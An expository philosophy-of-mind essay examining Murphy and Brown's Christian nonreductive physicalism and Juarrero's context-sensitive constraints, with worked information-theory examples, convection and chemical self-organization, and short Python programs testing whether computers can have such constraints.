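# Context-Sensitive Constraints, Christian Physicalism and Digital Computation

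## Why some Christian thinkers turned to dynamical systems

Nonreductive physicalism is the view that people are wholly physical, but that the laws of their lower-level parts, such as neurons, do not by themselves explain or govern their mental life. Two of its Christian defenders are Nancey Murphy, a philosopher, and Warren Brown, a neuropsychologist, both at Fuller Theological Seminary. In *Did My Neurons Make Me Do It?* (2007), they try to show how thoughts and reasons can affect what a brain does even if there is no soul.

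These thinkers took the central step of their argument from Alicia Juarrero, a philosopher of action at Prince George's College in Maryland. Juarrero does not write as a theologian, and her 1999 book *Dynamics in Action* starts from the difference between a wink and a blink. She holds that a self-organizing whole constrains its parts by changing what they are likely to do, without pushing them. This idea is not defined in terms of brains or persons, so it is fair to ask whether it also applies to other things, including computers.

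### Giving up a separate soul

As a graduate student in the 1970s, Murphy found the arguments about mind and body so frustrating that she resolved to avoid them. Murphy (2013) recalled in *Do Humans Have Souls?* that Brown changed her mind. The Scottish neuropsychologist Malcolm Jeeves had just lectured on brain localization, the matching of mental abilities to regions of the brain, and had argued that it made the soul an increasingly awkward idea. Brown feared that once nonreligious writers popularized such results, the public would conclude that science had refuted Christianity. He wanted to publish a book before the dispute became as heated as the one over evolution, and he and Murphy edited *Whatever Happened to the Soul?* (1998) with H. Newton Malony.

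The scriptural argument is much older than the neuroscience. In her Metanexus talk *Nonreductive Physicalism and Free Will*, Murphy traced it to the biblical scholar H. Wheeler Robinson, who argued in 1911 that the writers of the Hebrew scriptures were not dualists and that translators had read dualism into them by way of Greek. The Hebrew word *nefesh* became *psyche* in Greek and "soul" in English, so Adam becomes a "living soul" in older Bibles and a "living being" in recent ones. Murphy relies most on a distinction from the New Testament scholar James Dunn. Greek philosophers often wanted to know which parts make up a person. Dunn thinks the biblical writers used words like "flesh" and "spirit" for the whole person seen from a certain angle, and that Paul's contrast between the two is between ways of living.

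Murphy concludes from this only that the Bible leaves Christians free to consider physicalism. Catholics and Calvinists have less freedom to do so, because their doctrine includes a period of conscious awareness between death and the general resurrection, which seems to require a soul. That doctrine was never essential to Anabaptists, and Murphy belongs to an Anabaptist body, the Church of the Brethren. She also has pastoral reasons. She does not want neurobiology courses to drive young people out of the church, and she asks her seminary students in Prague, most of them from formerly Communist countries, why they would make materialist neighbors believe in a soul before leading them to Christ.

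Murphy's evidence from the brain consists largely of cases where local damage removes something people once credited to the soul. One stroke patient lost only the use of color words. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, survived an iron rod through his frontal cortex and kept his intellect, but lost control over his conduct. Such cases show that the mind depends on the brain, which a dualist can accept, since the soul may need a working brain to act through. Murphy concedes this and says that no finding could disprove dualism. She treats physicalism as the core assumption of a research program, to be judged by how well the program explains things. Jones and LaRock (2021), in *From Murphy's Christian Physicalism to Lowe's Dualism*, answer from the dualist side that she overestimates neuroscience.

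### What physicalism puts at risk

In *Physicalism Without Reductionism*, Murphy (1999) accepts that matter needs no extra ingredient to produce a mind, but rejects causal reductionism, the thesis that the behavior of the parts determines the behavior of every whole they make up. The first claim seems to imply the second. If every mental event is a brain event, and each brain event follows from the one before by the laws of neurobiology, the thought that accompanies it appears to have no effect on what happens next. A mathematician would accept a proof because certain neurons fired, regardless of the proof's merits. The problem is worse for a theologian, because responsibility before God and the justification of beliefs about God both presuppose agents who act for reasons.

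Murphy used the term "nonreductive physicalism" for some years before she could explain how physicalism could avoid reductionism. In *Is "Nonreductive Physicalism" an Oxymoron?*, a paper she gave to the American Philosophical Association in December 2008, she admitted that when she adopted the term about ten years earlier, its "nonreductive" half "was just a place holder." She was sure that reductionism had to be false, because otherwise the philosophers in the room "must have just been taking turns making noises at one another." This argument is weak because it shows only how much people would lose if reductionism were true, which is no evidence that it is false. Murphy partly acknowledges this by quoting Wittgenstein's warning that when we say something simply *must* be so, a mental image may have captured us.

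Murphy's 1999 article had offered an argument built on supervenience, the relation in which something has a higher-level property in virtue of its lower-level ones. In her example, she and a friend agree that a lit window means "I'm home" on Mondays and "I'm out" on other days. The same electrical state carries opposite messages, and no electrical description of the lamp includes the day of the week, so the message does not reduce to the electricity. This is a good argument about descriptions, but it does little for causes, because the current flows through the bulb in the same way on Monday and Tuesday. To defeat causal reductionism, Murphy needed a case in which the higher level makes a difference to what the lower level does.

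Murphy looked for that difference without relying on a gap in physics, unlike the philosopher Robert Kane, who had defended free will by giving undetermined quantum events a role in the brain. In her Metanexus talk, she argued that determinism among neurons threatens freedom only if causal reductionism is also true. A higher level can select among variants whether deterministic or random processes produce them. Nobody can therefore use her argument to exclude a computer merely because its circuits behave predictably.

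### From overpowering to selecting

Downward causation is the influence of a whole on what its parts do. Roger Sperry, a neurobiologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1981 for his work with split-brain patients, was among the first to press the idea. Sperry (1980), in *Mind-Brain Interaction*, dated his change of mind to the spring of 1964, when he was preparing a lecture on brain evolution and concluded that mental powers must control electrical events in the brain from above. He insisted that he was not a dualist, since he thought no mind could exist apart from a functioning brain.

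Sperry (1985) wrote in *Changed Concepts of Brain and Consciousness* that in any entity the lower-level forces are "enveloped, overwhelmed, and overpowered by the higher." His example is a molecule in an animal's body, which is carried through the air or across the plains because the animal flies or gallops. He is right that the animal's behavior matters, since nobody could explain a molecule's route across a field without mentioning the horse it was in. But at every moment of the gallop the molecule moves as its neighbors push and pull it, and no higher-level force overpowers the molecular ones. Sperry comes closer to later accounts when he says that the spacing and timing of a thing's material elements, as much as the elements themselves, make it what it is. He does not explain how a mental force could overpower a physical one while the laws of physics stay the same.

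Murphy found more help in the psychologist Donald Campbell, who did not treat downward causation as a contest of forces. Campbell (1974), in *Downward Causation in Hierarchically Organized Biological Systems*, used the jaws of worker termites and ants as his example. Murphy went through it step by step in *Getting Mind Out of Meat*, a lecture at Seattle Pacific University in January 2000. An engineer working with the same materials could hardly design a better jaw for gnawing wood. The bottom-up explanation is that the termite's DNA directs the making of the proteins that make up the jaw. This is true but doesn't explain why the termite has this DNA rather than one of the countless other sequences chemistry allows. Random variation produced many kinds of jaw, insects with useful ones survived and reproduced more often, and their DNA is the DNA now present. The surroundings of the whole insect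 therefore helped determine which molecules exist inside it, while every one of those molecules obeyed the laws of chemistry throughout.

Murphy liked this explanation because nothing in it is mysterious. But natural selection works on populations over generations, while a person makes a decision with one brain, perhaps in a minute. Murphy tried to shorten the time scale. According to Counterbalance's *Supervenience and the Downward Efficacy of the Mental*, a summary of another of her essays, she argued that the physical and intellectual environment strengthens some neural connections and not others, so that a culture's standards of reasoning shape the networks people reason with. This kind of selection happens within a single lifetime, but it still explains how a brain came to have its present wiring and leaves open what the brain as a whole contributes once the wiring is in place.

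In a 1995 essay that Murphy quotes at length, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick argued that any physical constituent has many causal powers, only some of which are active in a given situation. Which ones are active depends partly on the pattern the constituent belongs to. Many such patterns persist while their material changes, as a hurricane does while air streams through it, and some help to sustain themselves by activating the right powers in their parts. Van Gulick called this "selective activation" and stressed that it changes no law of physics. Murphy's Seattle lecture includes an example that illustrates the idea, though she calls it silly. Nothing much happens when a flashlight shines on a pound of hamburger, but the same light may make a live animal jump up and run because its flesh is organized differently.

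A reductionist can accept all of this and still ask how the pattern activates anything. Murphy raises the objection herself. To affect a part is to make it do something it would not otherwise have done. If the pattern does this by ordinary physical means, physical laws govern the interaction and the causation is bottom-up after all. If it does this by other means, the account becomes "spooky," since the rabbit's organization consists of physical parts in physical relations. Tabaczek's *The Metaphysics of Downward Causation* raises the same dilemma against Van Gulick and concludes that only a return to Aristotle's wider notion of cause will resolve it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had meanwhile convinced many of his colleagues that nonreductive physicalism is a contradiction in terms.

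In *Dynamics in Action*, an article condensed from her book, Juarrero (2000) argues that systems whose levels affect one another require a notion of cause other than the collision of billiard balls. According to John Collier's review of *Dynamics in Action*, she traces the mistake to Aristotle, who assumed that whatever starts a motion must be distinct from what it moves. If she is right, the reductionist's dilemma offers too narrow a choice, because a whole can change the probability of what its parts do by the way it connects them. She calls such a connection a context-sensitive constraint, meaning one that makes the probability of an event depend on other events. Murphy regards this as the most significant development in the whole line of thought. It adds to Van Gulick's work a theory, with its own vocabulary, of how self-organizing systems form and persist.

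### States, attractors and algorithms

A *state* is everything about a thing at one moment that affects what it will do next. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and its velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum passing its lowest point may be moving left or right.

A thing's *state space* is the set of all states it could be in. The pendulum's state is given by two numbers, so its state space is a plane, and each swing traces a curve on it. Murphy's 1999 article uses a four-dimensional example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, with one axis for each of four kinds of taste receptor. The taste of peaches fills a small region of that space.

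A *dynamical system* is anything whose state changes over time by a rule. The pendulum changes continuously. Other systems move in steps, and a single number can be one of them. Take the rule "halve the number and add one":

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ/2 + 1

Starting from 10, the rule gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75. Both sequences approach 2 because each step halves the distance to it.

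The number 2 is this system's *attractor*, a state or pattern to which a system returns from many starting points. A pendulum with friction has one too, since it ends up hanging still. *Downward Causation*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, describes attractors as regions of state space that a system can enter but not leave, and uses them to explain how a whole affects its parts. In its example, a snow crystal, the properties of water molecules ensure sixfold symmetry, but small disturbances during growth decide which of the many sixfold shapes will form. Once the shape exists, it limits where molecules can sit. One can see why this appealed to people in Murphy's position, since the whole restricts the parts without any molecule breaking a law. A reductionist will point out that the restriction comes entirely from the molecules already in place.

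An *algorithm* is a finite set of exact rules for turning one discrete state into the next. One example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. From 48 and 18 it goes to 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. By the definitions just given, Euclid's method is also a dynamical system. Its state is a pair of numbers, its rule takes each pair to the next, and many starting pairs end at 6 and 0. The terms "algorithm" and "dynamical" are therefore not enough to distinguish computers from self-organizing systems.

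In 1999, Murphy used "algorithmic" more narrowly, to mean the older style of modeling the mind, in which programmers write rules for a linear sequence of transformations. She preferred networks that learn by trial and error, such as one that learns to tell an underwater mine from a rock by guessing and getting feedback on whether each guess was correct. But that network also runs on a computer.

Murphy and Brown apply Juarrero's idea of context-sensitive constraints to brains. Could a clocked, discrete, error-corrected computer have such constraints, or only calculate what a system with them would do? Does it matter whether programmers wrote the computer's rules by hand or a network learned its connection strengths from data?

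## What context-sensitive constraints are

In ordinary English, a constraint takes options away. Juarrero starts with an example, the knee joint, which lets the lower leg bend backward but not forward. But if all constraints worked like that, organisms would be able to do less as they evolved and grew, when in fact they can do more. So some constraints must create options. To explain how, Juarrero turns from mechanics to information theory, the mathematical study of messages, in which a constraint is a rule that makes a sequence of signals less random.

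She takes her idea of randomness from Lila Gatlin, a biophysicist who applied information theory to DNA in a 1972 book. For Gatlin, the most random state consists of events that are "both independent and equiprobable." Events are *equiprobable* when every outcome is as likely as every other. They are *independent* when knowing one of them does not help anybody predict another. A sequence can lose either property and keep the other, so Juarrero distinguishes two kinds of constraint:

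- A *context-free constraint* moves events away from equal probability. In English, *e* is much more common than *z*, whatever the surrounding letters.
- A *context-sensitive constraint* moves events away from independence. In English, *u* is a fairly uncommon letter, but after *q* it is almost certain.

### Gatlin's two measures

Gatlin put a number on each of these departures from randomness. Both numbers use *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the next symbol is. If symbol *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

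*H*₁ = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles the result. With *a* different symbols, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ *a*. *The sounds of science* (2024) gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, whose DNA uses its four bases equally often, so that each base can carry the full 2 bits. Gatlin's measure of context-free constraint is the amount by which a sequence falls short of this maximum:

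*D*₁ = log₂ *a* − *H*₁

Her measure of context-sensitive constraint is the amount by which the previous symbol reduces uncertainty about the next:

*D*₂ = *H*₁ − *H*(next | previous)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains about a symbol once one knows the symbol before it.

Biologists still use *D*₂, though they write it in different ways. *Study on the Influence of mRNA, the Genetic Language, on Protein Folding* calculates it from the frequencies of single bases and adjacent pairs. *Ubiquitous conservative interaction patterns between post-spliced introns and their mRNAs* writes it as the information that neighboring bases share, which is equivalent. Even a random sequence will show a little dependence by chance if it is short, so the second paper treats neighbors in a sequence of *N* bases as dependent only when *D*₂ is at least 15.65/*N*, or about 0.016 bits for a thousand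 bases.

A sequence of two symbols shows how the measures come apart. Suppose A and B are equally common, but each symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. A typical stretch looks like this:

AAAAAAAABBBBBBBBBBBBBAAAAAABBBBBBBBB

Because A and B are equally common, *H*₁ is 1 bit, the maximum for two symbols, and *D*₁ = 0. There is no context-free constraint. But anyone who has just seen an A can be fairly sure that another A will follow:

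*H*(next | previous) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

So *D*₂ ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, all of it due to context.

For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, whatever it did before, the two values are swapped, with *D*₁ ≈ 0.53 and *D*₂ = 0. The two sequences are equally predictable, since a good guesser will be right 90% of the time with either. The guesser can always say "heads" for the coin but has to see the previous symbol for the As and Bs.

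*D*₂ measures dependence only between adjacent symbols, but symbols further apart can also depend on each other. *Sequence analysis of origins of replication in the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genomes* therefore applies the same measure to non-adjacent bases. In the sequence of As and Bs, symbols two places apart match 82% of the time and share about 0.32 bits. *D*₂ can also miss a dependence that involves more than two symbols. For example, if each new symbol is usually A when the two before it match and usually B when they differ, the previous symbol alone does not help predict the next, so *D*₂ = 0. The previous two together still make the next symbol easy to predict. A *D*₂ of zero therefore does not rule out context-sensitive constraint, although a positive *D*₂ in a long sequence is good evidence of it.

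### The card game

Murphy explains the distinction with a card game from Juarrero's 1999 book. Four players share out a 52-card deck. Juarrero writes that before the game each player has a 1/13 chance of receiving at least one ace, and Murphy quotes the figure without correcting it. It is wrong. One card has a 1/13 chance of being an ace, because 4 of the 52 are aces, but each player gets 13 cards. A player has no ace only if all four are among the other 39 cards, and the probability of that is

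(39/52) × (38/51) × (37/50) × (36/49) ≈ 0.30

Each player therefore has about a 70% chance of at least one ace.

Juarrero's point survives the correction because it concerns how the probability changes, whatever its starting value. Once players A, B and C have all four aces between them, player D's chance falls to zero, and nothing has pushed D or D's cards. Even the contents of A's hand alone make a large difference:

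| Aces in A's hand | Chance that D has at least one ace |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 0% |

The example's arithmetic is a lesser problem than its reliance on conditional probabilities, which cannot by themselves show whether one event affects another or is only evidence about it. Juarrero needs one event to affect another if a constraint is to be a kind of cause. Once the dealer has shuffled, the order of the deck settles what everyone will get. If A then shows three aces, onlookers should change their minds about D's hand, but the cards in it stay the same. If the dealer instead reshuffled the remaining cards before dealing each one, an ace going to A would affect what D received, because D could no longer get that ace. Yet the probabilities in the table are the same for both ways of dealing.

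### Letters into words

Juarrero's main example of a constraint that creates options is spelling. If all letters were equally likely and independent of one another, writing would be like static on an untuned television, where anything can appear and none of it is a message. English restricts its letters in both of Gatlin's ways. Some letters are more common than others, and the next letter depends on the ones before it. After *-tio* near the end of a noun, for example, the next letter is very unlikely to be *a*. These restrictions limit which letters can appear, but they make words possible, and further restrictions on words make sentences possible. With 26 letters, people can write a huge number of words and an unlimited number of sentences.

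One could object that constraints never increase the number of possible strings. Of the nearly 12 million (26⁵) five-letter strings, only some thousands are English words. The sequence of As and Bs also has less variety than a series of fair coin tosses, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty per symbol instead of 1. The restrictions do, however, distinguish words from other strings. A reader who sees "informatipn" knows at once that it is a misprint and what it should be, because hardly any similar strings are words. Juarrero can accept the objection, because she holds that restrictions on letters create new options at a different level, in what speakers can say.

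She also thinks that context-sensitive constraints achieve this with less loss of variety than context-free ones. Using a few letters nearly all the time would make a language more orderly, but it would waste most of the alphabet. The bent coin has this problem, since tails hardly ever comes up, while the sequence of As and Bs is just as orderly and uses both symbols equally. According to Juarrero, Gatlin saw the same advantage in evolution. Gatlin argued that vertebrates developed so many new forms because their context-free redundancy, *D*₁, stayed constant while their context-sensitive redundancy grew. This was a bold conjecture in 1972, before anyone had sequenced a whole genome, but the distinction between the two kinds of constraint does not depend on it.

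### Parts and wholes

The constraints so far have linked one letter or hand of cards with another. Murphy and Brown need more than this, because they want a whole person or brain to affect its own parts. Juarrero further divides context-sensitive constraints into two kinds. *First-order constraints* link things at the same level, such as neighboring letters. Once such links have formed a whole, it places *second-order constraints* on its parts. Takaki, in *Juarrero, Polanyi, and Complexity*, quotes her chemical example, in which a series of reactions becomes a loop when molecule Z speeds up the production of molecule A. From then on, in her view, the organization of the whole network constrains each molecule in it.

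Slime mold amoebas can live separately, but they can also gather into a slug that moves as a single body. An amoeba in the slug behaves differently from one on its own, and Juarrero treats the difference largely as a measure of the second-order constraints on the amoeba. Biologists could check one consequence of her account. If the constraints from the whole weaken, the behavior of the parts should vary more widely, and the whole should become unstable.

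Juarrero describes a system's constraints as a landscape, which connects them with attractors, the states to which a system tends to return. Valleys are the states the system is likely to be in, and ridges are the states it tends to avoid. A deep valley stands for a habit that is hard to break. A completely flat landscape would mean that every state was equally likely, and Juarrero thinks nothing with such a landscape would count as a system. Takaki considers her use of these mathematical ideas largely metaphorical and notes that she sometimes writes as if the structures were literally in the world. The criticism is fair where nobody has measured the probabilities, as with a person's intentions, but one can calculate them for a string of letters or a deck of cards.

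Juarrero most wants to explain intentions. She suggests that an intention is a second-order constraint that keeps changing the probabilities of lower-level processes while a person acts. This would explain how someone who means to wink can guide the movement throughout, whereas a push ends once it has set something moving. Her hypothesis is about brains, so examples from spelling can clarify it but cannot confirm it.

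The card game does not fit well with the distinction between first-order and second-order constraints. Juarrero says that the rules impose second-order constraints on the players, but the players did not produce the rules by interacting, as amoebas produce a slug. Other people made the rules beforehand. If such rules can impose second-order constraints, then a computer is not disqualified from having such constraints just because somebody wrote its program.

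In *Context Changes Everything* (2023), Juarrero replaced this pair of terms with three. *Enabling constraints* join separate things into a coherent whole. *Constitutive constraints* hold that whole together, and they become *governing constraints* when they regulate how it and its parts behave. For example, when soldiers fall into step on a bridge, their adjustments to one another are enabling constraints. The resulting shared rhythm is a constitutive constraint, and it is also a governing one insofar as it keeps each soldier in step. Enabling constraints correspond roughly to the old first-order constraints, and governing constraints to the second-order ones.

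The 2023 book also defines constraints in general. According to extracts on the web page *Emergent Constraints, Emergent Regularization, Emergent Self-Regeneration*, they "raise or lower barriers to energy flow without directly transferring kinetic energy." This is more physical than the definition in terms of probability, and a list of symbols on paper might not satisfy it. A working computer would satisfy it more easily, because in a transistor, the tiny switch from which engineers build processors, a voltage raises or lowers a barrier to the flow of current. Juarrero's list of constraints also includes codes, iteration and recursion, all of which programmers use routinely.

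### A die, a knee, a thermostat and a program

Murphy's example of a context-free constraint is a die, because earlier throws do not affect the next one. But by Juarrero's definition a fair die has neither kind of constraint, because its six numbers are equally likely (*D*₁ is zero) and its throws are independent (*D*₂ is zero). Juarrero mentions a fair die only to contrast it with the letters of a language. A better example would be a loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time, which has a *D*₁ of about 0.42 bits and a *D*₂ of zero. One could defend Murphy by saying that the shape of a fair die is already a constraint, because a cube can rest on only six faces while a ball can rest on any point of its surface. But then the amount of context-free constraint depends on which outcomes one counts as possible in the first place.

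The knee has both kinds of constraint. It never bends forward, whatever the rest of the body is doing, which is a context-free constraint. It also connects the thigh to the shin, so knowing where the thigh is narrows down where the foot might be. This dependence between their positions is a context-sensitive constraint. A door hinged to a frame has one too, so having a context-sensitive constraint is no sign of life or mind.

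A thermostat adds feedback. Suppose it switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and changes nothing in between. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was recently colder or warmer. Whether the heating is on therefore depends on both current and past temperatures, and the heating in turn affects the temperature. This is a context-sensitive constraint, and unlike the shuffled cards, the heating and the temperature affect each other.

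Juarrero would probably still say that the thermostat differs from a slime mold. She contrasts self-organizing systems, whose regulation comes from their own parts, with devices such as electrical generators, which need a governor, or regulator, added from outside. But a system can organize itself even if its parts are manufactured. Juarrero also lists generators, along with heart cells and water molecules, among the things that can stop behaving independently when a larger system forms, and generators that feed the same power grid do keep one another in step.

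The last test is a short program in the language Python:

```python
import random

symbol = random.choice("AB")
while True:
    print(symbol)
    if random.random() < 0.1:
        symbol = "B" if symbol == "A" else "A"
```

The program chooses A or B with equal probability and prints it. Before each subsequent print, it has a one-in-ten chance of switching to the other letter, and it continues until someone stops it. The output is the same kind of sequence as in the worked example, with *D*₁ = 0 and *D*₂ ≈ 0.53 in the long run. By the statistical definition, these few lines of code produce a context-sensitive constraint. Language models, which predict each word from the words before it, produce such constraints on a far larger scale.

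Python calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, and anyone who knew that value could predict every letter, so a skeptic might object that the program is not really random. But a shuffled deck is also predictable to anyone who knows the order of the cards, and Murphy does not think that determinism among the parts rules out influence from the whole. Programmers could also use random numbers from electrical noise instead, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ would stay the same.

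The letters on the screen are actual letters, and each one depends on the one before. Because this statistical dependence is real, it rules out another possible reply, that the program only simulates a constraint as a weather model simulates rain without making anything wet.

Takaki raises a more serious difficulty, which is that conditional probability applies to very many things, and in most of them nobody would say that a new whole has emerged. Takaki therefore thinks Juarrero's real contribution is second-order constraints, which she described in 1998 as "alterations in the probability distribution of a system's state space." But with a small change to the code, a simple program can meet that description too. The program could start with 101 random letters and then give each new letter a 90% chance of matching the majority of the previous 101. The majority is only a collection of letters,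 but it sets the probability of each new one. The program would soon be printing mostly As or mostly Bs, and it would almost never switch. In Juarrero's landscape, it has two deep valleys with a high ridge between them.

This program still lacks much of what Juarrero finds in a slime mold. A programmer told it to follow the majority, whereas the slug forms because of what the amoebas do to one another. Juarrero also says that self-organizing wholes preserve themselves by letting in only some materials and removing inefficient parts, but the pattern of As and Bs does nothing to keep the computer running. These differences may matter, but they concern how a whole arises and what keeps it going, which neither *D*₁ nor *D*₂ measures. Anyone who denies that computers can have the constraints Murphy and Brown need will have to argue from something other than probabilities.

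## Self-organization far from equilibrium

The programs in the last section met a definition based only on probabilities. Most of Juarrero's examples come from physics and chemistry, where patterns can form without anyone designing them and need a steady supply of energy to last.

A cup of coffee on a table cools to room temperature and then stops changing. It has reached *equilibrium*, a state with no net flow of heat or matter, and no one can tell from the cold coffee how hot it once was. Juarrero is interested in systems kept away from equilibrium by a flow of energy. Some of them develop ordered patterns, which the chemist Ilya Prigogine named *dissipative structures*. These patterns last only while energy or matter flows through them. The whirlpool above a bath drain, for example, disappears when the water runs out. A snow crystal is not a dissipative structure, because it keeps its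 shape in a freezer with nothing flowing through it.

### How a convection cell forms

One of Juarrero's main examples is the Bénard cell, a pattern of circulating liquid named after the physicist Henri Bénard. According to *The Memory of Life Itself* (Aubin, 2008), Bénard exhibited these cells in 1900. Scientists then neglected the experiment for decades, until a drastic reinterpretation made it an important part of chaos theory.

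The easiest version to analyze is a thin layer of water between two horizontal plates, with the lower plate warmer than the upper one. If the temperature difference is small, the water stays still and heat passes upward by conduction, as faster molecules bump into slower ones. The warm water at the bottom is slightly lighter than the cooler water above it, so any portion that moves up a little tends to keep rising. But friction within the water slows it down, and it loses heat to the water around it until it is no longer lighter.

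The *Rayleigh number* compares the tendency to rise with these two obstacles:

*Ra* = *g* α Δ*T* *d*³ / (ν κ)

Here *g* is the strength of gravity, α is how much the water expands per degree, Δ*T* is the temperature difference and *d* is the depth of the layer. In the denominator, ν measures the water's internal friction and κ measures how fast heat spreads through it. The critical value is about 1,708 for water between two solid plates. All small movements in the water die away below this value, but some grow above it.

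In a layer of water 5 millimeters deep at room temperature, each degree of temperature difference between the plates adds about 1,770 to the Rayleigh number, so the water starts to circulate when the difference reaches just under one degree. The Rayleigh number increases with the cube of the depth, so a layer twice as deep needs only about an eighth of that difference.

Water cannot rise everywhere at once, because other water must sink to replace it. Above the threshold, the layer therefore divides into long parallel rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep, and neighboring rolls turn in opposite directions. Juarrero instead describes hexagonal cells, which are typical of shallow liquids with an open surface, where surface tension helps drive the flow.

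The rolls strongly affect where a molecule is likely to go. In still water, it wanders at random, and after ten seconds it has typically drifted about 0.2 millimeters up or down, with equal probability. In the rising part of a roll, where the water moves upward at 0.1 millimeters per second, the flow carries it one millimeter in the same time. That is five times its typical random drift, so it will almost certainly end up higher than it started. Its collisions with other molecules are as violent as ever, and between them it travels millions of times faster than the flow.

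Juarrero discusses this example in *Downward Causation*, an essay on Prigogine and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (not the website entry of the same name). She emphasizes that context-sensitive constraints create long-range correlations. Water molecules act on one another over about a nanometer, but once rolls form, the direction of the water at one point is a good guide to its direction several millimeters away. It is a further question whether the roll also causes the molecules to move as they do, since the roll consists only of moving molecules.

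### Valleys, ridges and chance

Takaki's complaint that Juarrero uses landscapes as metaphors does not apply to convection, because physicists can calculate the landscape. Let *A* be the strength of the flow, positive if a particular roll turns clockwise and negative if it turns counterclockwise. Near the threshold, and in suitable units, *A* changes at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = ε*A* − *A*³

where ε is the fraction by which the Rayleigh number exceeds its critical value. If ε is negative, both terms drive *A* toward zero, so still water is the only attractor. If ε is positive, a weak flow grows until the two terms cancel, which happens at *A* = √ε or *A* = −√ε. At 4% above the threshold, for example, the attractors are 0.2 and −0.2.

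The same equation describes a marble rolling slowly downhill on a surface of height −ε*A*²/2 + *A*⁴/4. Below the threshold, the surface has one valley, at zero. Above it, the surface has two valleys, one for each direction of rotation, separated by a ridge at zero.

Perfectly still water could in principle stay on top of the ridge forever, but the random motion of the molecules or a slight vibration of the table tips it to one side. Nothing in the equation favors either direction, so which way the roll turns is a matter of chance, and it then keeps turning that way for as long as the conditions hold. The direction cannot be predicted from the depth and the temperatures alone. Juarrero concludes that systems like this are historical in a way that cooling coffee is not, and she quotes Prigogine's remark that they "carry their history on their backs."

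She also describes the transitions as abrupt, discontinuous and irreversible, which is too strong for these rolls. The threshold is sharp, but the flow just above it is very weak and strengthens gradually. If someone turns the heat down, the rolls fade and the water comes to rest. Some other transitions do involve jumps that are hard to undo, but the simplest convection cell shows that self-organization does not require one.

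The equation better supports her prediction that a system's behavior varies more widely as its constraints weaken. Just below the threshold, disturbances die away in a time proportional to 1/|ε|, so they last ten times as long at 1% below it as at 10% below. Juarrero also applies the idea to people, suggesting that someone who keeps acting out of character may be close to a crisis. Because chance can decide what happens at a turning point, she thinks one can often explain it only afterward, by telling the story in detail. Her example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose decision to leave her husband and children makes sense to an audience that could not have predicted it.

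Juarrero herself says that complex systems theory can serve as a "theory-constitutive metaphor." It may well be a good metaphor for people, but the fact that the mathematics works for water is not evidence that it also describes decisions.

### Lasers and chemical loops

In a laser, a power source excites atoms, which can then release the energy as light. Atoms in an ordinary lamp do this at random moments. But light passing an excited atom can trigger it to emit more light in step with the passing wave, and the laser's mirrors send the light back and forth past the atoms many times. Once the power is high enough for this triggered emission to add light faster than the laser loses it, one wave comes to dominate, and most of the atoms' light is in step with it.

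The wave consists entirely of light from the atoms, yet it sets the timing of their emissions. Juarrero quotes the physicist Hermann Haken as saying that this happens although "there is nobody to give orders." The resulting beam can cauterize flesh, which the atoms' separate waves cannot. Engineers built the laser, but it organizes itself, as the generators on a power grid do.

Her chemical example is *autocatalysis*, in which a substance speeds up its own production. In the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture changes color back and forth between red and blue, often in waves that spread across the dish. Juarrero illustrates it with a simplified scheme of four steps:

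- A → X
- B + X → Y + Q
- 2X + Y → 3X
- X → P

The third step is autocatalytic because it consumes two molecules of X and produces three. It makes X accumulate faster and faster, but it also uses up Y. When Y runs short, the amount of X falls, Y builds up again from B and X, and the cycle repeats. If every rate constant is 1 and the concentrations of A and B are held fixed, the mixture oscillates indefinitely whenever B is greater than 1 + A². For A = 1, the threshold is B = 2. Above the threshold, the attractor is a repeating cycle instead of a single state.

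Juarrero thinks that autocatalysis differs fundamentally from convection. In a Bénard cell, the pan and the heater come from outside, and she accepts that in this respect the cell belongs with tornadoes and machines. In autocatalysis, she says, the loop of reactions creates the conditions for its own pattern. The loop is a real difference, but the reaction still depends on outside conditions. X can sustain itself only while something supplies A and B, and in a sealed dish the colors stop changing when the ingredients run out. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) group oscillating reactions with convection cells and flames.

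Juarrero also believes that an autocatalytic loop can select its own parts, an idea she takes from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz. Suppose A helps produce B, B helps produce C, and C helps produce A. If a new molecule D does C's job better, a loop containing D will grow faster and use up more of the shared ingredients, and C may disappear. Eventually other molecules could replace all three originals while the loop continues. Juarrero calls this selection by the whole, because D's contribution to the loop is the reason it replaces C.

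This is natural selection on a small scale within one system, and it doesn't take generations, as it did for Campbell's termites. But it requires alternative molecules that can do the same job, and the four-step scheme has none because its ingredients are fixed. A loop can therefore be autocatalytic without any selection, so Juarrero's argument from selection applies only to chemistry that has such alternatives.

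### The virtual governor

A steam engine's governor is a pair of weights that swing outward as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. An engineer can point to the governor, and the engine runs unsteadily without it.

Electrical generators that feed the same grid need no such extra part to keep in step. A generator that gets slightly ahead of the others takes on more of the load, which slows it down, and one that falls behind takes on less and catches up. The generators behave as if one governor controlled them all, which is why that governor is called "virtual." Juarrero describes self-organizing systems as "virtual governors that give orders to themselves." She gives the example of the heart, whose cells are more stable together than alone.

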